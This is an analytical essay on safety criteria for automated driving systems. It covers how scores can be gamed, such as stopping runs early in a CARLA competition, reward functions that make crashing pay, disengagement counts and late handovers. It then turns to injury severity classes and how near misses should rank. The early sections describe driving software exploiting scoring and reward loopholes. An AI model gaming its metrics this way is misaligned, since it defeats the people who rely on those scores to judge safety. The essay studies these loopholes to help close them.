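In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) describe deliberately cutting runs short to raise their score. They had entered driving software in a competition on CARLA, the open-source simulator that Myers and Saigol also used. The competition's scoring system, Leaderboard 2.0, multiplied the percentage of the route completed by an infraction score. That score started at 1 and shrank with each offence, by a factor of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that stopped halfway without an offence scored 50, while one that finished the route but hit two vehicles scored 100 × 0.6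 × 0.6 = 36.

If infractions multiply the score by a factor I for each kilometre driven, the expected score after a fraction x of a route L kilometres long is

100 · x · I^(xL).

The score rises in proportion to x, but the infraction factor shrinks exponentially, so the whole expression peaks at x = 1/(L ln(1/I)). Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their software and took L as about 10.3 km, which put the best stopping point 1.18 km from the start. Because these were estimates, they set the car to stop after 1.5 km.

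On the competition's long validation routes, completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5% and the driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. With the test town withheld from the training data, the score rose from 1.08 to 3.73. Both gains are well above the variation on the official leaderboard, where identical software's scores could differ by more than a point between submissions.

The car in this experiment stopped without crashing, so the result shows that a shorter run can raise the score, but not whether a crash can. A crash might have raised it too. If every run had ended at the same point with the car stuck against another vehicle, the extra factor of 0.6 would have cut the score from 5.10 to about 3.1, still three times the score for driving on. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that collisions in CARLA frequently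 lead to blocked routes and timeouts.

Other teams may have benefited from stopping early without planning to. None of the good entries on the leaderboard completed much more than 18% of the route, and Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them were stopping early, explicitly or implicitly. The next version, Leaderboard 2.1, has a revised infraction penalty that strongly encourages finishing the route. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised score on long routes because the original score can fall as a car covers more of the route, even if its rate of infractions stays the same.

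### Escaping penalties in training

Some driving software learns by *reinforcement learning*. It drives in simulation, receives a number called the reward at each time step, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward over an *episode*, which is one attempted drive. If a collision ends the episode, the software receives no further deductions from its reward.

Suppose a planner takes ten time steps a second and loses 0.1 points for each step in which it follows too closely and 10 points for a collision. If it has 30 seconds left in dense traffic and can't open the gap, it would lose 30 points by carrying on but at most 10 by crashing immediately. Crashing gives a better score whenever the collision penalty is smaller than the net deductions that crashing avoids. The planner can usually avoid those deductions by dropping back, so the incentive to crash matters mainly when the planner is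 boxed in or has not yet learned to drop back.

Ending the episode can also have the opposite effect. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast round a track by rewarding speed. After a collision, a separate controller got the car going again within a few seconds. Standard training methods treat a collision as the end of the task, so the estimated value of an action that leads to a crash leaves out the rewards the car would get after recovering. Honda and colleagues call this a hidden collision penalty. Its expected size is γ^τ · V, where V is the value of driving on after recovery, τ is the number of time steps until recovery, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The penalty is therefore larger when the car recovers faster.

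This term works as a penalty because V, the value of the rest of the drive, is positive when driving earns reward. If deductions outweighed rewards, V would be negative and the term would reward crashing. So a designer has to check the sign of V to know whether ending an episode at a collision discourages or encourages crashes.

Some published rewards leave room for the bonus. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) deducts 1 point plus the car's speed in metres per second for a collision, and 10 points for a timeout. A car about to run out of time therefore loses fewer points by hitting something at less than 9 m/s (about 32 km/h). The paper lists 20 to 25 points for straying more than 3.5 metres from the lane, without a minus sign but described as a penalty. If it is a deduction, a crash at less than 19 m/s (68 km/h) loses fewer points than swerving that far to avoid one. These comparisons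 show which outcomes score higher, but a trained car may never find or use the opportunity.

In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the software loses points for crossing lane markings, but a collision overwrites the total reward with a fixed penalty. As under a type criterion, the collision replaces the smaller failures instead of adding to them. Crashing would improve the total reward only if the smaller deductions could exceed the fixed penalty.

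Other recent designs avoid the problem by making it worthwhile for the car to keep driving. *CaRL* (2025) rewards the car at each step for the share of the route it completes, and scales that reward down for lesser faults. A collision ends the episode and subtracts a further 1.0, so the car loses future progress and has no running deductions to escape by crashing. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that its software learned safe driving even with a collision penalty of zero, as long as it could earn no reward after a collision. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that has collided stays where it is, still receives observations, and becomes an obstacle for the others.

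### What published reward functions favoured

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked reward functions from earlier research by calculating the total reward for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and for a car that never leaves its parking space. They surveyed 19 publications and examined ten in detail, nine of which included enough information for the calculation. In seven of the nine, the drive that crashed had the higher total.

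Here the advantage of crashing usually comes from the points the car collects for speed or progress before the impact. The points from half a journey can outweigh the collision penalty. The reward function that CARLA's developers published in 2017 is an extreme case. As Knox and colleagues record it, the car gained 1 point per metre of progress and lost 2 points for moving entirely into the other lane. It lost only 0.00002 points for the maximum collision damage, the same amount it gained by moving forward 0.02 millimetres. A collision ended the episode, so the main deterrent was the loss of points for later progress.

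Another of the ten functions deducted 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time. A car that could no longer finish in time would therefore lose 50 points at the end whether it crashed or waited.

For the two functions that ranked the parked car higher, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. In their illustration, a successful 1 km trip scores 10, a crash scores −10 and parking scores −5. Driving and parking score the same if one trip in four succeeds, since 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5. For each crash, the car then drives a third of a kilometre on successful trips and half a kilometre on the trip that ends in the crash, or 0.83 km in total.

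None of the nine published functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest function, a driver could crash about 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for that group and still be acceptable. The calculations involve assumptions about trip lengths and how well the car drives before it crashes, but the gap is so large that these could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion. One of the nine functions was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

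Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loophole in the trained software's behaviour, and they think trial and error may be the reason. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by hand until the software drove acceptably, which would probably remove any loophole that showed up in their tests. A loophole that appears only in other traffic, or after longer training, could remain. The audit is therefore good evidence that researchers publish rewards that rank a crash above staying parked, but it is no evidence that cars trained on those rewards learned to crash.

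One reason to keep collision penalties weak is that, if the penalty is large and the software still drives badly, it may correctly learn that the best policy is not to move. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes the same difficulty early in training, when a car is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal and so learns to avoid actions such as hard acceleration. To avoid this problem, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from software that already drives reasonably well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

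They also object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", because these imply that the software is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed function. Descriptions of an ADS that passes a margin test by colliding should likewise place the fault with whoever wrote the score, unless the system's developer chose that behaviour.

One way to find loopholes in a driving score is to take a recorded drive that contains bad behaviour, change it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and compare the two scores. Someone drafting a safety criterion could use this method in reverse, extending a recorded near miss until the vehicles touch and checking whether any result improves.

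### Disengagement counts

The people supervising a test vehicle on public roads can affect its results. A *disengagement* occurs when the automated mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues write that California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to report miles per disengagement and to file a report on each collision.

Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles with identical software and face the same ten risky situations. The first company's safety drivers take over in all ten, and there are no collisions. The second company's drivers take over in four and let the software handle the other six, one of which ends in a collision. The first company reports 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second reports 2,500, so the second company scores better on that measure despite the collision.

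Knox and colleagues point out that miles per disengagement can fall while miles per collision rises, or the reverse, depending on when safety drivers prefer to step in. They recommend reading the two figures together, and criticise the disengagement figure because it does not account for how difficult the driving was or how bad the outcome would have been if the driver had not stepped in. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) also consider miles driven and disengagement reports far from sufficient for judging risk.

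The incentive is clear from the arithmetic, but Knox and colleagues do not report that any company told its drivers to hold back. A difference between two companies' figures does not prove that one did, because cautious drivers and easy routes also change the count.

### Control that returns to the driver before impact

A collision can also go uncounted in an automated system's record if the system gives up control just before impact. In June 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the human was supposed to be supervising throughout, but the same problem would arise with an ADS that can hand over control to a person.

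If an assessor assigns each crash to whoever has control at impact, a crash in which the driver takes over from the automated system at the last moment counts as the driver's. A margin violation that began two seconds before impact, while the system was in control, would still count against the system. The system's record would then show a near miss, even though there was a collision.

A threshold criterion can't correct this by itself. The event would still count at the lowest threshold, as a margin violation or worse, but would be missing from every collision count. The assessor first has to attribute the crash to the automated system, for example by including any crash within a set time after the system gives up control.

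The documented late handovers don't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to avoid responsibility. Forward-collision warnings also went off just before impact in most of the 16 crashes, which fits the simpler explanation that the car detected the obstacle too late. Either explanation would have the same effect on a careless count.

### Completing a manoeuvre while making the harm worse

A test may also check whether a vehicle completed a required manoeuvre. After a fault or a collision, for instance, an ADS may have to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a further crash. Pulling over is often the right way to do this, but that depends on what has just happened.

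On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman beneath it, dragging her about 6 metres. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision.

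As the car pulled over, it dragged the injured woman and harmed her further, yet a score for moving out of the traffic lane would have improved. The car was following a procedure that would have suited the collision it had wrongly detected, and nobody has shown that it moved to improve a score. A rule that counts only the first impact would also miss the dragging, as would a run that ends at contact.

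To catch a failure like this, the assessor has to treat the impact and the pull-over as one event and rate it by the worst harm the person suffers. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a crash of this kind.

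## Choosing severity classes for collisions

To rate the Cruise crash by the worst harm the pedestrian suffered, an assessor needs a set of severity classes ranked from least to most severe. Every collision, from a scraped mirror to a death, needs a class, or it will be left out of every count. The class should depend on quantities that the vehicle or simulator logs, such as impact speed, so that two assessors with the same log reach the same result.

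No existing scale does all of this well. Scales based on actual injuries rank harm most accurately but depend on doctors or police officers to assess those injuries. Scales based on physical quantities can also be used in simulation, but only with a model to estimate the likely injuries from a crash.

### Recorded injuries

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which crash researchers use worldwide, grades a single injury as minor (1), moderate (2), serious (3), severe (4), critical (5) or maximal (6). A person's maximum AIS, or MAIS, is the grade of their worst injury. Someone with a moderate arm injury and a serious chest injury has a MAIS of 3 and falls in the group MAIS3+, which covers grades 3 to 6. Someone with five moderate injuries still has a MAIS of 2.

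MAIS grades one person's injuries, so a drafter needs a further rule to grade a crash. The simplest rule is to use the highest MAIS of anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. A crash that seriously injures four people then gets the same grade as one that seriously injures one. If the number of people injured matters to the regulator, the criterion can count injured people instead of crashes.

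Police records are easier to get than medical ones. In the United States, officers use the five KABCO codes: K for a death, A for a suspected serious injury, B for a suspected minor injury, C for a possible injury and O for no apparent injury. The officer judges the severity at the roadside, without a diagnosis. German statistics count a person as severely injured after at least 24 hours in hospital, so someone who stays two nights for observation may count as severely injured even if their AIS grade is only 1 or 2.

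Mixing severity scales can make an ADS look safer than it is relative to human drivers. If a regulator takes the human rate of severe injuries from German police records but counts only injuries of AIS 3 or higher for the ADS, the human rate includes injuries that the ADS rate leaves out.

Police codes are easy to group into nested counts. Waymo's 2025 crash statistics include crashes with any reported injury and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (codes A and K). A fatal crash counts in both. Waymo also reports crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, but this count isn't nested with the others, because a car can kill a pedestrian without setting off an airbag.

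Recorded injuries also depend on luck. The same side impact may hurt nobody if the passenger seat is empty but kill a frail passenger sitting there. When a fleet has had only a few crashes, one such coincidence can decide whether the fleet meets a limit. A simulated crash has no recorded injuries, so engineers have to grade it by the injuries it would probably cause.

### The ISO 26262 classes and impact speed

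According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the ISO 26262 standard defines severity as an estimate of the extent of harm in a potentially hazardous event, and harm as physical injury or damage to persons. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes the standard's severity classes, which range from light injuries (S1) to injuries that people may not survive (S3).

The standard's guidance also defines the classes by injury probability. A crash is S1 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of AIS 1 or higher, S2 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing one of AIS 3 or higher, and S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing one of AIS 5 or higher. A crash that meets several conditions takes the highest class, and one that meets none is S0.

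*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) converts the classes into impact speeds for a car that rear-ends a stationary one.

| Class | Likely injuries | More than a 10% chance of | Impact speed, front to rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | – | Up to 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) |
| S1 | Light and moderate | AIS 1 or higher | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s (19 to 28 km/h) |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening, survival probable | AIS 3 or higher | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s (28 to 37 km/h) |
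| S3 | Life-threatening, survival uncertain | AIS 5 or higher | Above 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) |

Speed bands are convenient because every log contains the speed, but each set of bands applies to only one kind of collision. These bands describe the risk to belted people in the front seats of the striking car. An impact at 18 km/h is S0 for them, but it could seriously injure a pedestrian. A drafter who uses speed bands therefore needs separate sets for pedestrians, side impacts and other kinds of collision, all derived from the same injury probabilities so that each class means the same thing in every set.

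The drafter also has to specify which speed the bands refer to. For people inside a car, injury models often use *delta-v*, the change in the vehicle's speed during the collision. Delta-v is about half the impact speed when a car hits a stationary car of equal mass, and close to the full impact speed when it hits a heavy truck. Czarnecki and Kuwajima conservatively treat the whole impact speed as delta-v. A crash at 10 m/s is then S2, but if the two cars have equal mass and the assessor uses the true delta-v of about 5 m/s, the same crash is S0.

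The bands also let engineers apply the "or higher" wording to the design of the car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima model a car that should brake gently from 54 km/h behind a stopped vehicle, and calculate how long its braking can cut out before a crash of each class becomes possible. Interruptions that add up to more than 2.76 seconds may cause a crash of S2 or higher. They put all of these in one group, including those of more than 3.57 seconds, which may cause an S3 crash. A designer can then limit the probability of the whole group.

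### Airbags and verbal descriptions

The ISO classes are broad, and S0 is the broadest. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) classifies 47 contacts from 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. Eighteen were real, and 29 came from simulations of what the vehicle would have done if its safety driver had not taken over. Thirty contacts were S0, 17 were S1, and none were S2 or S3. The S0 contacts ranged from a pedestrian or cyclist touching a stationary car to minor rear-end crashes. Because ISO defines harm as harm to people, a scratched bumper and a costly crash without injuries can both be S0. A regulator that cares about property damage would have to divide the class.

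Schwall and colleagues divided S1 by whether an airbag deployed, or would have deployed, in any vehicle. In simulated crashes, they assumed frontal airbags would deploy at a delta-v of at least 10 mph (16 km/h). Eight of the 17 S1 contacts met the airbag criterion. Counting only the automated car's airbags would have missed two of the three real crashes with deployments, because only the other vehicle's airbags deployed in those two.

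Assessors will rarely disagree about whether an airbag deployed, but deployment depends on the vehicle's design as well as on the crash. It is useful for subdividing a class of car-to-car collisions, but it can't rank those collisions against ones with pedestrians or cyclists.

Other developers define their classes entirely in words. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) adapts the ISO classes for Vay, a company whose staff drive cars remotely. The lowest collision class is a "significant chance of minor damage to vehicle", and the highest is a significant chance of an accident with life-threatening injuries or deaths. The paper uses the scale to sort 183 occasions when a safety driver in the car took over from the remote driver.

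This scale covers damage as well as injuries, but it doesn't specify how large a chance counts as significant. One assessor might draw the line at 5% and another at 30%. Hans and Adamy identify harsh braking by a logged deceleration of more than 2.5 m/s², which anyone with the data can check. Verbal classes are adequate for deciding what to train drivers on, but in a pass/fail criterion they would make the result depend on who classified the collisions.

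### BMW's injury levels

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the injury severity scale used for BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The scale simplifies the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) to three levels: I1+ is a light injury or worse (AIS ≥ 1), I2+ is a severe injury or worse (AIS ≥ 3), and I3 is a fatal injury (AIS ≥ 5).

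These levels start at the same AIS grades as the ISO classes S1, S2 and S3. Their labels are approximate, since a moderate injury (AIS 2) counts only at the "light" level and some people survive the AIS 5 injuries labelled "fatal".

In an invented example, Werling and colleagues assume that human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. The count is then 900 for slight injuries or worse (I1+), 150 for severe injuries or worse (I2+) and 10 for deaths (I3). The paper labels the I2+ figure "slight injuries and higher", which must be a slip because the figure excludes the 750 slight injuries. BMW compares the system's rate with the human rate separately at each level.

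Myers and Saigol chose their "or worse" wording to stop a vehicle from escaping a limit by crashing. Werling and colleagues give a different reason, mathematical convenience, in a footnote. The chance of a light injury or worse always rises with impact speed, whereas the chance of only a light injury rises and then falls, because at high speed more of the injuries are severe or fatal.

The curves in this table are invented, but they have the shape that the footnote describes.

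| Impact speed | Light or worse | Severe or worse | Fatal | Exactly light | ISO class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 30% | 2% | 0% | 28% | S1 |
| 50 km/h | 80% | 25% | 5% | 55% | S2 |
| 80 km/h | 98% | 75% | 40% | 23% | S3 |

The chance of only a light injury is the chance of a light injury or worse minus the chance of a severe injury or worse. As speed increases, this difference grows while the first chance rises faster than the second, and shrinks once the second rises faster. In the table, it peaks near the middle speed and is lower at 80 km/h than at 20 km/h.

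Engineers usually fit a *logistic curve* to injury data, P = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bv)), where P is the chance of injury, v is the speed, and a and b come from crash records. If b is positive, the curve rises at every speed. It can therefore describe the chance of a "light or worse" or "severe or worse" injury, but no logistic curve in speed can describe a chance that rises and then falls, such as the chance of a light injury only.

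A vehicle can meet a limit on crashes with exactly a light injury if its crashes become more severe. Suppose a regulator sets that limit at 50, and a vehicle has 100 crashes at 50 km/h. About 55 of them would be expected to cause exactly a light injury, so the vehicle fails. If all 100 crashes had happened at 80 km/h, the expected number would be only 23 and the vehicle would pass, even though crashes with a severe injury or worse would have risen from 25 to 75. Under a limit on crashes with a light injury or worse, 80 crashes would count at the lower speed and 98 at the higher one.

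### What happens at the edge of a class

A class defined by a probability needs a cut-off, and a crash just below it falls into the milder class. Waymo uses such cut-offs when it tests how its cars respond to other people's mistakes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) compares the cars in simulation with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. For each collision, software uses the impact's direction and speed to estimate p(MAIS3+), the probability that a person involved suffers an injury of AIS 3 or higher. The collision counts as a "serious injury event" when p(MAIS3+) reaches 5% for a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

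Suppose vehicle G has 100 collisions with other cars, each with a 4% chance of a serious injury, and vehicle H has two, each with a 6% chance. Both of H's collisions count as serious injury events, and none of G's do. A limit on serious injury events alone would therefore favour G, even though an average of four of its collisions would cause a serious injury, over 30 times H's average of 0.12. Kusano and colleagues also compare the total number of collisions, which would show that G has far more.

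The most severe of the 47 contacts in Schwall and colleagues' data was a borderline case. In this simulated collision, another driver turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the car had slowed by only 12 mph when they collided. Schwall and colleagues placed the collision in S1, close to the boundary with S2. A slightly higher estimate of the injury risk would have given the company one S2 collision instead of none. The count of exactly S1 would have fallen from 17 to 16, while the count of S1 or worse would have stayed at 17.

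With a single cut-off, a collision's severity class can only stay the same or go up as the probability of injury rises. But if the cut-offs differ between people, a collision that is more likely to injure someone can get a lower class. Suppose an ADS is about to hit a car, with a 6% chance of a serious injury, and swerves into an adult cyclist instead, with a 9% chance. Under Waymo's cut-offs, only the collision with the car would count as a serious injury event, so swerving would make it easier to stay within a limit on the pooled total.

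Kusano and colleagues compare the ADS with the human model separately for conflicts with vehicles and with vulnerable road users, rather than relying on a pooled total, and use the same cut-offs for both. They chose the lower cut-off for children because their pedestrian injury curves did not account for age. Someone drafting a single limit for all road users could instead use a separate injury curve for children and keep one cut-off for everyone, which would preserve the order.

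A collision's severity class also depends on whose injury the probability describes. Suppose an ADS hits another car, with a 4% chance of a severe injury in its own car and an 8% chance in the other. If the assessor uses only the higher figure, the crash falls below a 10% cut-off. But the chance of a severe injury in at least one of the cars is 4% + 8% − (4% × 8%) = 11.7%, which is above the cut-off. Werling and colleagues combine the probabilities this way because a crash counts toward one of BMW's levels whenever at least one person has an injury of that level or worse.

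### Adding probabilities instead

An assessor can avoid cut-offs by adding up each crash's probability of causing a severe injury or worse. If that probability is pᵢ for crash i, the expected number of crashes this severe is p₁ + p₂ + p₃ and so on. The sum is four for vehicle G and 0.12 for vehicle H.

BMW's framework calculates the probability of an I2+ injury in each simulated encounter, so no crash has to be assigned to a severity class. In one example, a stopped vehicle sticks out into the lane ahead. Werling and colleagues simulate 100,000 of these encounters with varying speeds, positions and sensor errors. The average probability of an I2+ injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, counting encounters without a collision as zero. If a car meets this situation once in 50 hours, the rate is 0.02 × 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one crash with an I2+ injury in 890,000 hours. The figures are illustrative,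 since Werling and colleagues put clarity ahead of realism in their examples.

The method also avoids a cut-off for the sensors. Treating every late detection as a complete failure would overstate the risk, because a car that detects an obstacle late may still brake enough to make the crash less severe.

Adding probabilities keeps the main benefit of threshold limits, provided each sum covers an injury level *or worse*. A faster impact raises all three probabilities, so no sum can fall. Each sum is the expected value of a threshold count, and a regulator can set limits on the sums just as it would on the counts.

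The drawback of sums is that they depend heavily on the injury model. With classes, an error in the model changes the count only for crashes near a cut-off. For example, Czarnecki and Kuwajima put the start of S2 at 7.8 m/s, while a second model they cite reaches a 10% chance of MAIS3+ at about 8.3 m/s. The two models put a crash at 8 m/s in different classes, but give the same class for a crash at 7 m/s or 9 m/s. With sums, an error affects every crash, so if a model gives half the true risk at every speed, the calculated rate is half the true rate.

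Minor contacts can inflate the estimate of severe injuries, because a logistic curve never reaches zero, even at a speed of zero. If a = −6, the formula gives a contact at almost no speed a 0.25% chance of a severe injury. A thousand such contacts in car parks would add 2.5 severe-injury crashes to the sum, although they might actually cause none. A drafter should check the injury curve at low speeds, where a vehicle is likely to have most of its contacts, before adding up the results.

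Werling and colleagues calculate each car's delta-v by assuming that the two vehicles move together after impact, which is another source of error. Under this assumption, if a 2,000 kg ADS car hits a stationary 1,000 kg car at 45 km/h, its speed changes by 15 km/h and the lighter car's by 30 km/h. A model that covered only the ADS car's passengers would leave out the people in the lighter car, whose speed changes more.

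Comparing the ADS with human drivers reduces the effect of these errors only if the same injury model is used for both. Kusano and colleagues use one model for the Waymo car and the simulated human, so an error that affects both equally largely cancels out. BMW compares a modelled injury rate for the system with recorded injuries among human drivers, so an error in the injury model directly affects the result.

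For crashes on public roads, nested counts of recorded injuries are the easiest for outsiders to check. For simulated tests, sums of "or worse" probabilities seem better than classes, because they distinguish between vehicles like G and H. But the regulator has to fix the injury model before testing starts and rescore earlier results whenever the model changes. Otherwise a developer could lower its injury rate by choosing a more favourable model, without changing how the vehicle drives.

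## Where near misses and other non-collisions rank

Injury scales rank collisions, but many of the events a regulator wants to limit don't involve a collision. A near miss leaves no injury to grade, so the drafter has to measure its severity another way and decide where it ranks relative to a crash. For example, the drafter must decide whether it is worse for an ADS to touch a traffic cone at 3 km/h in roadworks or to pass 20 cm from a child at the kerb at 60 km/h. Neither event injures anyone, and only the first is a collision.

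### Measuring a margin

In the formulas below, d is the gap to the vehicle ahead, v₁ is the speed of the ADS and v₂ is the speed of the vehicle ahead, assumed constant. In the first three examples, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) cuts in 12 m ahead of the ADS, which is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | d / (v₁ − v₂) | 12 / 5 = 2.4 s |
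| Time gap | d / v₁ | 12 / 20 = 0.6 s |
| Required deceleration | (v₁ − v₂)² / 2d | 25 / 24 = 1.0 m/s² |
| Lateral clearance | Sideways distance between centres, minus half of each width | 1.3 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.2 m |

In the last example, a car 1.8 m wide passes a child 0.4 m wide. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the maximum deceleration the vehicle can achieve. Regulators in several countries use the time gap for recommendations and as a threshold for fines, according to Westhofen and colleagues.

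These measures can disagree. If the ADS follows 5 m behind a car and both are travelling at 20 m/s, the time gap is only 0.25 s, but the time-to-collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero because the gap isn't closing. Those last two measures also show no danger in the pass by the child, because the two paths never meet. Only lateral clearance shows how close the pass was, but it doesn't depend on speed, so passing at walking pace would give the same 20 cm. Westhofen and colleagues reject a similar measure, the closest predicted distance, for a left-turn scenario because it takes too little account of the turning vehicle's speed. A drafter therefore needs a minimum clearance that increases with speed.

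### Trading one margin for another

Myers and Saigol point out that an ADS can give up one margin to gain another, for example by braking harshly to widen a gap. To match the other car's speed and end up t seconds behind it, the ADS has to brake at (v₁ − v₂)² / 2(d − v₂t). After the cut-in above, a final time gap of 0.5 s requires braking at 2.8 m/s², 0.6 s requires 4.2 m/s², and 0.7 s requires 8.3 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road.

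If the regulator sets one limit on short gaps and another on harsh braking, it is setting limits by failure type. A vehicle over its limit for short gaps can brake harder and move some of those events into the harsh-braking count. A single count of encounters in which *any* margin falls below its minimum removes the incentive to shift events this way, but it treats an encounter that breaches two margins the same as one that breaches one.

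Harsh braking can also injure people without a collision. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Reed, 2022), a report for the British transport research company TRL, describes an automated shuttle in Utah that made an unnecessary emergency stop in 2019 and threw a passenger to the floor, bruising and cutting the passenger's face. With more sensitive emergency braking, a vehicle misses fewer hazards but makes more unnecessary stops, which matters most when passengers stand or sit without belts. A scale that puts every non-collision below every collision would rank that passenger's injury below touching a traffic cone. The drafter can prevent this by defining the injury classes to include any injury the driving causes, whether or not there is a collision.

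### Four rankings, two events

The table compares four ways to rank non-collisions. The third column shows how the vehicle's results change if it drives past the child instead of touching the cone.

| Ranking | What it requires | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Below every collision | A record of contacts and a minimum for each margin | Looks like an improvement |
| By potential harm | An assumed impact and an injury curve for each kind of road user | Looks worse |
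| On a separate margin scale | Minimum margins by speed and kind of road user | Depends on the room left under each limit |
| By expected harm | An injury curve and an estimate of the chance of contact | Looks worse |

The simplest option is to rank every near miss below every collision, as Myers and Saigol do. This guarantees that hitting something never scores better than narrowly missing the same thing, but not that the more serious of two different encounters scores worse. The earlier limits allow 100 events per million hours that are margin violations or worse, and 10 that are contacts or worse. A vehicle with 80 margin violations and 11 cone touches per million hours exceeds the contact limit. If a near miss with the child replaces one cone touch, the vehicle has 81 margin violations and 10 contacts, so it meets both limits with the same total of 91 events.

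The proof that a worse outcome can't improve a system's result under thresholds still holds, but "worse" means higher on the drafter's scale, which here ranks touching a cone above passing close to a child. Myers and Saigol's prescriptive rule would widen the difference. If an assessor treats the cone touch as a collision that the ADS caused, that one event fails the whole system, while the close pass by the child adds one event to a count.

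A developer could make this swap without meaning to. Suppose cones narrow a lane on one side and people stand on the pavement on the other. Tuning the software to reduce contacts would move the vehicle's path away from the cones and towards the people.

### Potential harm

One alternative is to classify a near miss as if the vehicle had made contact. The cone touch then stays in the lowest class, and the near miss with the child ranks near the top.

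Christer Hydén's well-known 1987 pyramid puts undisturbed passages at the bottom, then potential, slight and serious conflicts, and accidents at the top, so even a damage-only accident ranks above every conflict. Laureshyn, De Ceunynck and colleagues, in *Searching for the severity dimension of traffic events*, suggest defining severity instead as nearness to a serious injury or death, so that a collision that only scratches a bumper can rank below a high-speed near miss.

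*In search of the severity dimension of traffic events* (2016) turns the idea into a measure called Extended Delta-V, because most existing indicators measure only how close a collision was in time or space. Westhofen and colleagues give a related formula, *conflict severity*, which takes the delta-v that a crash would have caused at the moment evasive action began and subtracts what braking could have removed in the time left.

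Suppose a car approaches a stationary car of equal mass at 15 m/s and starts braking at 6 m/s² when it is one second from impact. Without braking, each car's delta-v would be half of 15, or 7.5 m/s. One second of braking removes half of 6, or 3 m/s, which leaves 4.5 m/s. If braking had started two seconds before impact, 1.5 m/s would be left. The score therefore reflects both how late the reaction was and how hard the impact would have been.

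*In search of the severity dimension of traffic events* reports that Extended Delta-V seemed to pick out the most severe encounters well in a case study of left-turning and oncoming vehicles at a junction with traffic lights, but calls for more work to develop and validate the measure.

The assessor also has to decide whose delta-v to use. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 25 kg child at 60 km/h, the car's speed changes by about 0.3 m/s and the child's by about 16.4 m/s. A score based on the car alone would treat this impact much like hitting a traffic cone. Using the child's figure requires a suitable injury curve. Westhofen and colleagues include a formula by Joksch that estimates the chance of death as (delta-v / 31.74)⁴, with delta-v in metres per second, which gives about 7% for the child. Joksch's formula is for crashes between two vehicles, where the car body protects the people inside, so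 7% is probably far too low.

Even with a good curve, ranking events by potential harm alone has two faults. First, passing the child at 2 m has the same potential harm as passing at 20 cm, so the drafter needs a minimum clearance to decide which passes count. Measures that include nearness, such as conflict severity, avoid this problem. Second, if the vehicle hits the child, the event stays in the class it already had as a near miss. A threshold criterion would keep the vehicle from benefiting from the collision but wouldn't count the collision as any worse, so the drafter has to rank actual contact above the near miss it came from.

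### A separate margin scale

The drafter can also put near misses on a separate scale from injuries, where every collision counts as a margin violation too. If the vehicle hits a child, for example, the event is included in both the margin count and the injury counts.

A margin scale based only on distance would rank the cone touch (0 cm) above the pass (20 cm), which repeats the original problem. The scale therefore has to distinguish people from objects and account for speed. For example, a drafter might require 30 cm of clearance from a person at walking pace and 1.5 m at 60 km/h, but only a few centimetres from a cone at 3 km/h.

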